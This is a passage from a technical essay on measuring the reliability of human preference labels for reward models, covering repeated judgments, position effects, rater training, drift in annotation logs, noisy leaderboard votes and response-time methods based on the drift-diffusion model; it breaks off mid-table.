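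Wu concludes that preferences depend on how one asks for them and that many labels may be unstable. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary project would already have recorded the label. Someone who correctly picks the heavier of two cylinders may still fail to notice when the experimenter hands back the lighter one. The justifications also contain evidence that many choices had reasons behind them. Of the 111 that described one of the answers without objecting, 62% described the answer no longer on the screen, apparently because those participants were writing from memory and had not read the page closely.

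The experiment shows that written explanations are a weak check on labels. If a rater misclicks, or a software error reverses the label, the rater will often give a plausible defence of the answer they didn't mean to choose when asked for reasons. Raters would probably miss most such mistakes on a confirmation page that shows only the selected answer. They might catch more if both answers stayed visible, as Wu notes they do on many professional platforms. Explanations also don't reveal a rater's habit of favouring one position. Wu cites a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

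Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, while Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. With 1,000 choices, random clicking would have produced between about 47% and 53% agreement, so the choices were not random. If the old labels and the new choices are equally reliable, 56.1% agreement means that each matches a shared preference about 67% of the time. But agreement may also have been low because people applied different standards, since the dataset mixes comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness while Wu asked only which answer was better. Wu could have distinguished unreliable choices from different standards by asking the same people to choose again.

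### Judging the same pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment on repeated judgments. In the main study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used personal information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

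| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–78% |

Strong preferences look more stable, as the threshold model predicts, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance in such small groups (p is about 0.17). The rate for slight preferences is a little better than it looks, because participants could answer "about the same" and the count, which includes all 75 repeats, treats a switch to a tie as a change. In the main study, 18% of the judgments were ties. Someone who answered at random and declared ties that often would repeat a preference only 41% of the time, not 50%.

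Because of these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" label. It predicted 72.8% of the choices, which they describe as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. That comparison makes the model look closer to the best possible accuracy than it is. If every pair is equally difficult, a rater who repeats 73.9% of their choices makes their usual choice 85% of the time, and a model that always predicted the usual choice would be right equally often. If the rater instead always makes the same choice on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy is 73.9%. The true limit is somewhere between these figures. Two judgments per pair aren't enough to determine it, but a third or fourth judgment of the same pairs would help.

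### What repeats add to agreement between raters

A second rater could not have replaced the repeats in that study, because only the participant knew which answer to their own question they preferred. In most projects, several people can judge the same pair, and repeats then show how much of their disagreement comes from each person's inconsistency and how much from the lasting differences between people described earlier.

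Let a be the probability that two different raters choose the same answer, and c the probability that one rater chooses the same answer twice. Each rater chooses answer A with some probability p. If the judgments are independent, then

c − a = 2 · (variance of p between raters)

averaged over the pairs. When everyone has the same p, the variance is zero and people disagree with each other exactly as often as with themselves. Suppose raters agree on 65% of pairs:

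| Rater repeats own choice | Disagreement due to inconsistency | Disagreement due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 points | 0 points |
| 80% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 35 points |

Collecting more judgments per pair averages away only the disagreement due to inconsistency.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement, but for similarity, not preference. Eight people used a five-point scale to rate how alike two answers were, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each person saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the positions of the two answers swapped.

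| Rating | Same score on repeat | Repeats within one point | Different raters within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 100% | 78.1% |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 100% | 84.1% |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 100% | 81.5% |

When raters scored an item a second time, they repeated their scores for meaning most often, yet meaning was also where they agreed with each other least after correcting for chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form). Much of the disagreement about meaning therefore seems to come from lasting differences in what people count as the same meaning. All 24 repeat scores fell within one point of the first score, which would happen less than 1% of the time if raters differed from themselves as often as from each other. But raters may have remembered their scores from 12 items earlier, which would make them look more consistent than they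 are.

### Reversing the order and showing identical answers

When a repeated comparison shows the answers in the same positions, a rater who always clicks left appears perfectly consistent. Reversing the positions exposes this habit. If two answers are equally good and a rater picks the one on the left 70% of the time, the rater will choose the same answer twice on 58% of same-order repeats but only 42% of reversed ones.

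A collector can measure order effects by comparing how consistent raters are when a pair is repeated in the same order and when it is repeated with the order swapped. If p₁ is the probability of choosing A when A is on the left and p₂ the probability when it is on the right, the two consistency rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)², provided the first showing uses each order equally often. Squaring the difference keeps raters with opposite habits from cancelling each other out, which can happen when left and right choices are counted across the whole project. But it also makes small habits hard to detect. If moving an answer from right to left raises its chance of winning from 45% to 55%, the two consistency rates differ by only one percentage point.

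Qiu and colleagues reversed the order of every repeated pair, so they could not make this comparison. Position should also matter less when people judge similarity, since A is as similar to B as B is to A.

They also gave each rater two pairs in which both answers were identical. Of the 48 ratings, 46 were the maximum similarity score and the other two were one point lower. This is good evidence that the raters were paying attention, at least to differences visible at a glance.

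When raters must choose between two identical answers, neither choice is correct, but any consistent preference must come from position because the score gap is zero. The forced-choice equation then gives the probability of picking the favoured side as λ/2 + (1 − λ) · F(b/s), which depends on the position offset but not on the quality of the answers. With 100 such trials, the share of left choices is known to within about ten percentage points, and with 400, to within about five. But raters who notice that the answers are the same may stop reading and click anywhere, so the offset might not match the one on real pairs. Identical pairs work better as an attention check if raters can declare a tie, because "much better" is then clearly a mistake.

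### How many repeats, and how far apart

How many comparisons to repeat depends on what the collector wants to estimate. If raters make the same choice about 68% of the time when they see a comparison again, the margin of error on that rate for the whole group shrinks as more comparisons are repeated.

| Repeated pairs | 25 | 75 | 150 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin of error (percentage points) | ±18 | ±11 | ±7 | ±5 | ±3 |

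These margins assume independent judgments. They should be wider when a few people supply most of the repeats, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people supplied 75. About 300 repeats spread over many raters are a reasonable minimum for a project-wide figure. When comparing two groups, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 59% and 74% requires about 145 repeats in each group, compared with the 29 and 46 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

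Screening individual raters is harder. Suppose that when shown the same pairs again, good raters repeat 90% of their choices and poor ones 70%, and the collector keeps anyone who repeats at least 17 out of 20. This rule would reject 13% of the good raters and keep 11% of the poor ones. With only five repeated pairs and a pass mark of four, it would keep more than half of the poor raters. Raters also need a similar mix of close and easy pairs, or those given more close pairs will be more likely to fail.

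Even an accurate screen can change whose views the data represent. In existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping the same number of people at random would also reverse some close votes, but they found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Giving such raters less weight in the model and checking how the results change is therefore safer than automatically deleting their judgments.

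The interval between repeated judgments also matters, because people may remember their choices after a few minutes and may have changed their minds after several months. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored a set of images again after six months. Agreement was moderate (weighted kappa 0.54), and most changes were between neighbouring scores. The researchers attributed the inconsistencies to the rater having become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. Noise moves scores in both directions, whereas a stricter standard mostly lowers them, so a collector should check the direction of the changes before treating them as errors. Repeating some pairs within a session and others weeks later would help separate noise from changes in standards.

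### Changing what raters look for

In the experiments above, everyone answered the same question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing the question or people's training moves them towards a particular rule for choosing.

In one experiment, participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple delivery game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. One rule for comparing paths is to add up the points earned along each, which is called partial return. Another is to measure how far the decisions in each path fall short of the best possible ones, which is called regret. The two rules can disagree, because a path that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal may earn more points than one that heads straight for the goal, but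 reflect worse decisions.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring system, then compared three ways of encouraging people to judge paths by partial return or by regret. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

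| Change to the task | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not reliably |

Training people to follow regret didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the people trained this way reported more trouble focusing. The control group also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third rule moved people towards regret instead.

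The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests compared individual judgments, and ten people who each judge 50 pairs do not provide 500 independent observations. Following the rule more closely also didn't always give better training data. When people had been trained to use partial return, the reward functions learned from their choices led to comparatively poor behaviour in the game.

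Better instructions can also make raters agree more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge text and images, revised its annotation instructions during development. The share of items on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. These figures compare an earlier and a later version of the task. They can't show whether the new instructions made people more accurate, because an instruction to prefer the longer answer would also raise agreement.

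### What raters believe about the model

Raters' judgments of an output may also depend on what they think the model can do. Someone might approve of a quick lane change by a self-driving car they consider skilful, but not by one they consider clumsy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) tested this by trying to change what people believed about a self-driving car's abilities, then asking for their preferences. A control group received only the standard instructions, which explained that the preferences would help improve a self-driving car.

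The researchers found that these beliefs significantly affected people's preferences. They analyzed one average per person, which avoids treating repeated judgments as independent. But the participants judged driving, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the effect would be for written answers.

People also choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants changed their behaviour to teach an AI the habits they wanted it to have, so their choices did not simply reflect what they would have accepted in an ordinary game. According to WashU, the researchers' university, participants acted so as to appear fairer. Treiman,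 Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that asking for consent to AI training can also change the data, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Preference raters usually know they are helping to train a model, so they may choose differently when asked "Which answer would you rather receive?" than when asked "Which answer should the model learn to give?" Data collectors should decide which question their project needs.

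### Training an observer or changing a preference

Psychophysicists also give their observers instructions and practice before they collect data. A person who practices comparing weights may become more sensitive, and the experimenter can check the improvement with a balance because practice doesn't change which weight is heavier. Even when there is a correct answer, feedback can affect more than sensitivity. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues on blue and purple dots, feedback changed people's criterion and left their sensitivity largely unchanged.

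The objection to training preference raters is that it may create the preference it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their underlying values into choices. That is plausible in the delivery game, because the researchers had taught everyone how many points each event was worth. Choices could be checked against the points, just as judgments of heaviness can be checked against the weight of the cylinder. Raters have no points table for jokes or advice about a divorce, so telling them what to look for may change which answer they think is better.

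Vague instructions don't produce a neutral measurement. Asked which answer is "better", one rater may think of accuracy and another of tone, and the collector won't know which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare preference collection to designing a survey, where every wording has some influence on the answers. When a project has a stated standard, such as factual accuracy or a safety policy, training raters to apply it is much like training a laboratory observer, because an expert can check the result. The objection to training raters is much stronger when the project wants to know what people like.

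A collector can test whether training reduces noise or changes what the labels measure by randomly assigning some raters to the training and others to a neutral question, then having both groups judge the same pairs twice. If training only reduces noise, trained raters will repeat their choices more often than untrained raters but favour the same answers. If trained raters reverse preferences that untrained raters held consistently, the training has changed what the labels measure.

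## Patterns in existing preference datasets

Few projects randomly assign raters to different instructions or show them the same pair twice. For the rest, researchers have to look for patterns in the finished labels. With thousands of judgments, they can detect effects that most experiments are too small to find. But data collectors seldom varied one thing at a time, so a pattern may have several possible causes.

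### The second response in HelpSteer2-Preference

HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset used earlier to compare loss functions, records which answer annotators saw as Response 1 and which as Response 2. Wang and colleagues hired the vendor Scale AI, which gave each task to three to five annotators. After rating both responses and choosing one, the annotators explained the choice in writing. Averaging the three most similar labels for each task gives these results:

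| | Response 1 preferred | Response 2 preferred | Response 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 55.6% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 51.6% |
| All decided tasks | 36.5% | 41.6% | 53.3% |

In the other 22% of tasks, the average rounded to zero. The logarithm of 41.6 / 36.5 is 0.13, so the labels appear to contain a position offset of about 0.13 in log-odds towards the second response. Chance can't explain this offset, because with 7,118 decided pairs, a share of 53.3% is more than five standard errors from an even split.

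Even so, we can't conclude that the preference for Response 2 is a rater bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or that the response annotators read last may have impressed them more. If the first explanation is right, the annotators may have judged fairly.

Annotators gave Response 2 the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, an offset of 0.15. They made these ratings before choosing, so a habit of clicking on "Response 2" in the forced choice can't fully explain the preference for second responses. Either the second responses were better on average, or they seemed better because they came second.

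Second, slight preferences account for 3.7 points of Response 2's 5.1-point lead, and stronger preferences account for the other 1.4. If felt differences across tasks followed a bell curve and something moved the whole curve towards Response 2, about 1.1 points should come from slight preferences and 4.0 from stronger ones. This is because tasks would leave the "slightly better" category for the stronger ones almost as fast as undecided tasks entered it. The observed split would fit annotators who pick the second response when they can barely tell the two apart, which is the hidden tie zone described earlier. It would also fit a subset of tasks in which two similar models competed and the slightly better one usually came second.

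The 0.13 offset also describes averaged labels, not any one annotator. Position matters little on easy pairs, so an annotator's own offset must be larger than the offset in the totals. If score gaps vary around zero with a spread of 2, an annotator with an offset of 0.21 would produce totals with an offset of 0.13. Averaging labels from several annotators who favor the same position has the opposite effect and exaggerates the offset.

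### How many pairs reveal an order effect

If the order of each pair is random, any reliable advantage for one slot must come from the order. Let d be the distance between that slot's share of wins and 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the collector needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4d²)

decided pairs.

| Second response chosen | 51% | 52% | 53.3% | 55% | 60% |
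|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset in log-odds | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Decided pairs needed | 19,600 | 4,900 | 1,800 | 780 | 190 |

Detecting an effect as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would take about 1,800 pairs, and the dataset has almost four times as many. Randomizing the order of the responses would have shown whether order caused the effect, at no extra cost. If three people judge a pair in the same order and the collector combines their labels, the pair counts once toward the 1,800.

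Checking individual raters takes much more data. If 20 raters share the 1,800 pairs, each judges 90, which is enough to detect a rater's bias toward one side only if they choose that side at least about 65% of the time.

Later processing can remove all evidence of position bias. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs from three collections of human preferences and randomly assigned the labels A and B to the responses in each pair before giving them to AI judges. This is sensible for testing the judges, but people will appear to have chosen A about half the time in the combined data, even if they originally favoured one position.

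With AI judges, researchers can run every comparison in both orders. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 language models and 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. On average, a judge picked the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of decisions and the second slot in 4.2%. After the swap, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same. Judges differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose the first slot both times in 45.7% of decisions, compared with 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

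The human labels in the same benchmark are harder to interpret. Excluding ties, annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. That is an offset of 0.3 to 0.6, well above the one in HelpSteer2-Preference. But only one person labelled each pair, seeing it in one order, and the responses came from five models. If the stronger models tended to appear as A, annotators with no position bias would have produced the same result.

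### Unstable ratings and majority verdicts

In some datasets, the same person happened to rate two nearly identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for such cases in the PRISM ratings and in PluriHarms, for which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 comparisons were inconsistent, and the median annotator's rate was almost the same. In PRISM, only 20% of 683 comparisons were inconsistent, but the median annotator's rate was 56%. This large gap suggests that a few consistent people supplied most of the PRISM comparisons, in which case the 20% mostly reflects their judgments and the 56% better describes a typical annotator.

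PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 71% of cases, people rated both versions within 15 points of each other, but in 17% their ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the reworded version 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 pairs of PRISM scores that were inconsistent even though the request and response were identical. They judged that 25, like the greeting described earlier, involved nothing to have a preference about, and that 14, like the question about Kanye, could be judged by different standards. Four looked like confusion or careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

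Removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also raised the average harmfulness ratings, because the more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did.

The filter may remove a minority view along with the noise. If lenient people are more likely to fail the consistency test, the remaining majority will be stricter, even if the lenient people meant what they said. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. The filter is therefore less likely to exclude a recognisable social group, but it could still exclude a minority opinion about harm that is spread across every group.

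The scale's upper limit may also create part of the link between leniency and inconsistency. Suppose two people's judgments of a request each vary from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 15 points. One person's typical rating is 60, and two of their scores will differ by at least 15 points 48% of the time. The other finds the request so harmful that their typical rating would be 110, but the scale stops at 100, so their scores will differ that much only 8% of the time. If most prompts draw high ratings, strict raters will look more consistent than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model, and these problems are reasons not to assume that it would.

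These are all ratings of single items. If a change in the rater's mood shifts both answers' scores equally, the ratings become inconsistent but the choice between the answers stays the same, so the 18.6% does not estimate how many preference labels would change.

### Fatigue and drift in annotation logs

Very little direct evidence on fatigue in preference labelling is public. The vigilance research described earlier covers a different kind of work, and the most informative annotation logs come from people who labelled single items rather than compared pairs.

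*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, in which three students judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The software recorded the time of every label. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although the increase was clear for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling with little attention.

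Runs can also get longer because one label is more common in a batch, even if everyone reads every tweet carefully. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run length is 1 / (1 − Σp²), where p is the share of each label. The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average of 1.62, in the middle of the observed range. If a late batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.85. To check for this, an analyst can shuffle each person's labels within a batch many times and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

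The fall in agreement is also hard to attribute to fatigue. The last batches coincided with university deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, but when more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. Batch number, deadlines and the spread of the work all changed together, so their effects can't be separated using a log of three people. The 0.98 may also be misleading, because the boundary between negative and neutral tweets was often unclear, and agreement this high could mean that the students sat together and discussed the tweets.

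Speed was not a useful warning sign of falling agreement here. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that fall came before agreement dropped. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

Runs of same-side choices are easier to interpret in a forced choice. If the order of the answers is random for every pair, a rater who responds only to content will choose sides as unpredictably as a coin toss, with an average run length of 2. Over 500 pairs, that rater should switch sides about 250 times, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the rater also repeats the previous side on 10% of trials regardless of content, the expected number of switches falls to about 225, which is just enough to notice.

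Another small study found less drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the phrase "rather than" in research papers annoys readers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. Each annotator labelled 40 items twice in each of two batches. One gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80 repeated items and the other on 67, and few of the changes were to or from "annoying".

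But both showings of an item were in the same batch, so the repeats could not reveal a change between batches. The second annotator found more uses annoying in the second batch than in the first. The first annotator found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main study and 17.9% in a later session. These were different uses, and the later session also included papers written by AI models, but the increase fits the first annotator's report of becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

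*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* addresses preference labelling directly, but it offers a hypothesis and an audit plan, with no new data on raters. It proposes that raters under strain, for example after reading about violence or self-harm, begin to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and it acknowledges that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

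The paper's arithmetic is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. If strained raters produce a share f of the labels, and strain raises their probability of choosing the supportive answer by δ, the overall probability of that choice rises by f · δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

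Labels collected under shared conditions also carry less information than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much statistical precision as labels from 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation in preference data, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

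To test the hypothesis, researchers need to know what each rater had been doing before each label. They could then detect a 15-point difference between strained and unstrained raters with about 550 independent labels on evenly matched pairs, a fifth of them from strained raters. Without that information, they could mistake a 53 to 47 split for a sign that one answer is slightly better. According to the paper, the hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions. Testing the paper's prediction that the preference for supportive answers grows with exposure requires data that only the companies and their vendors have.

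### Careless votes on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards use the same kind of data to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) took 55,000 of these votes, covering 64 models, replaced some with random votes and tracked the ranks of three models.

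| Random votes | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% careless votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. The earlier result that lapses shrink score gaps without changing the order applies to averages over unlimited data. Here the average model appears in about 1,700 votes, which leaves a standard error of about 0.05 log-odds in its score. Two models can therefore easily swap places if one would beat the other only 51% of the time. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks like chance. The experiment is better evidence that the models' scores are close together than that carelessness has a consistent effect.

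Votes cast deliberately to favour a model shift its ranking in a consistent direction. When Zhao and colleagues changed 10% of the votes to favour one of the three models, that model always rose, by between 4 and 11 places.

Careless votes are also hard to find afterwards, because attentive people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues recruited four motivated students, gave them unlimited time and asked them to judge answers to open-ended questions on separate criteria such as reasoning and organisation. The students' agreement was still only slightly above chance. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would therefore also remove careful voters.

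Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each user ranks the models overall, since people tend to agree more about models than about single answers. That requires many votes per user, which public platforms may not have. On the leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 60% of users had made three comparisons or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95% of the data.

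### What to record

For most of the questions in this section, an analyst needs only a few extra columns:

| Field | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Rater, as an anonymous code | Estimate each person's position offset, boundaries and consistency |
| Order of the answers, and whether it was random | Measure order effects |
| Model that wrote each answer | Separate order effects from differences between models |
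| Time at which the pair appeared and the rater answered | Look for drift over days and measure response times |
| Position in the session, and any breaks | Look for fatigue |
| Batch and version of the instructions | Separate changes in raters from changes in the task |

For its SEAL Showdown leaderboard, Scale AI adds a constant term to its Bradley–Terry model, which can absorb an advantage for one side of the screen. Another term marks the model the user was already chatting with, and a third accounts for how long each answer took to load. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

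Some fields are useful only in combination. For example, response time means little without the rater's identity, because some people are always fast. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from preference strength, therefore compares response times only within the same rater's answers.

Collectors should also keep every individual label, including ties and rejected tasks. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the averaged labels show that the second response had an advantage, but not whether all annotators favoured it slightly or a few favoured it strongly.

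## Response times as a second measurement of each choice

A rater may pick answer A after two seconds on one pair and after twenty on another, but both choices get the same label in the training data. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times might indicate how far apart two answers' scores are without asking raters how strong their preference is. Psychologists have a precise model of this relationship, and since 2024 several research groups have built reward-learning methods on it. The methods work well with simulated times and with times from simple choices about money. But when one group used times recorded while people compared texts, the reward model did no better than with random times.

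### Evidence accumulating towards a choice

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model in 1978. It describes a choice in three steps:

1. The rater takes in the two options. The duration of this step is the non-decision time.
2. The rater's evidence starts at zero. In each short interval dt it moves by v · dt plus a random amount with variance dt. The drift rate v is proportional to the score gap and is positive when A is better.
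3. The rater chooses A if the evidence reaches +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. The time since the start of step 2 is the decision time.

The boundary a represents caution. A rater with a larger a decides more slowly and more consistently. The model predicts both the choice and its average duration:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When v = 0, the mean decision time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2av, so this model predicts the same choices as Bradley–Terry and adds a prediction about time.

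If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a

This is because evidence grows by an average of v per unit of time, so its average value at the moment of choice is v times the mean decision time. The evidence at that moment is always +a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean choice.

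With a = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Drift rate v | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing A | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| Mean decision time | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Information with times, relative to choices alone | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 186 |

Between v = 2 and v = 4, the choice probability hardly changes, while the mean time roughly halves. Suppose a rater judges two pairs, one at each value of v, 20 times each. There is a 69% chance that all 40 choices favour the better answer, in which case the choices would not reveal which pair has the larger gap. The mean times, however, would typically differ by about three standard errors.

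The last row shows how many judgments without times give as much information as one judgment with them, when a rater judges the same pair repeatedly and *a* is known. The advantage is very large on easy pairs but small on close ones, which limits what times can add to preference data. One way to explain the agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported is that raters share the same preferences and express them 84% of the time. If so, perfectly measured decision times would add about 50% more information per choice.

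### From ratios to reward models

The recent work on reward learning starts with *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A bandit algorithm repeatedly selects which question to ask, with the goal of finding the best option within a budget, which here was the person's total response time. Li and colleagues assumed that an option's value is a weighted sum of known features, and estimated the weights by fitting a linear model to the ratio of mean choice to mean response time.

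Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and then simulated that participant's choices and response times, so the learning runs used simulated times rather than the recorded ones. In all three datasets, using response times made the algorithm less likely to pick the wrong option. The paper reports this gain as a spread of error rates across participants rather than as a single average.

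Their method averages repeated answers to each question, while preference datasets often have one answer per pair. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, proposed a loss that works with single answers:

loss = t · g² / 2 − c · g

Here t is the decision time, c is the choice coded as ±1, and g is the model's prediction of v/a, which can be computed as the difference between two reward scores. For one choice, the loss is lowest at g = c/t, so a slower choice favors a g closer to zero. Over many choices with the same true gap, the loss is lowest when g equals the average choice divided by the average time, the ratio above.

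Echenique, Fallah and Jordan used human response times from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted 40 others. The average error rate was 6%, and the model predicted better than one trained on choices alone. It also estimated that people were more patient than the choice-only model did. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. They count this as accurate, but it suggests that the model predicted too wide a spread, because even a strongly skewed distribution usually has fewer values that close to its mean.

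Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, tackled a different problem. One way to use the ratio is to estimate the expected time for every pair first and then fit the rewards, but any mistake in the estimated times then distorts the rewards. Their loss avoids most of this distortion:

loss = (c − (t − t̂) · r̂ − r · t̂)²

In this formula, t̂ is a preliminary estimate of the expected time, r̂ is a preliminary estimate of the difference in reward, and r is the final estimate. The middle term corrects for the gap between the actual and expected time. As a result, small errors in t̂ and r̂ affect r only through their squares and products. If both are off by 10%, the resulting error in r is on the order of 1%.

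Sawarni and colleagues also proved that the error of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their estimate's error grows only polynomially. This is because choices become almost certain very quickly as v increases, but mean time shrinks only in proportion to 1/v, as the table above shows.

The experiments used only simulated response times. The most realistic one used images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text. An existing reward model supplied the "true" values, and a drift-diffusion process generated both the choices and the times. The new loss gave clearly lower errors than ordinary training, though the paper plots the results without giving a percentage gain. The results are good evidence that the mathematics works with complex models, but they don't show how people's response times behave, because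 the simulated raters followed exactly the process that the method assumes.

### When raters have different preferences

Response times could also help when raters disagree. Suppose three-quarters of raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and one-quarter strongly prefer B (v = −3). A then wins 55% of choices, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks A higher. But the average drift rate is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.375, which favours B. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives +0.13, which still favours A, because raters with weak preferences take longer and so count for more in the average time.

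Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a way to recover the average. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its decision time, with the weights designed so that the expected result for any rater is exactly that rater's v. With a = 1, the weights are:

| Decision time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
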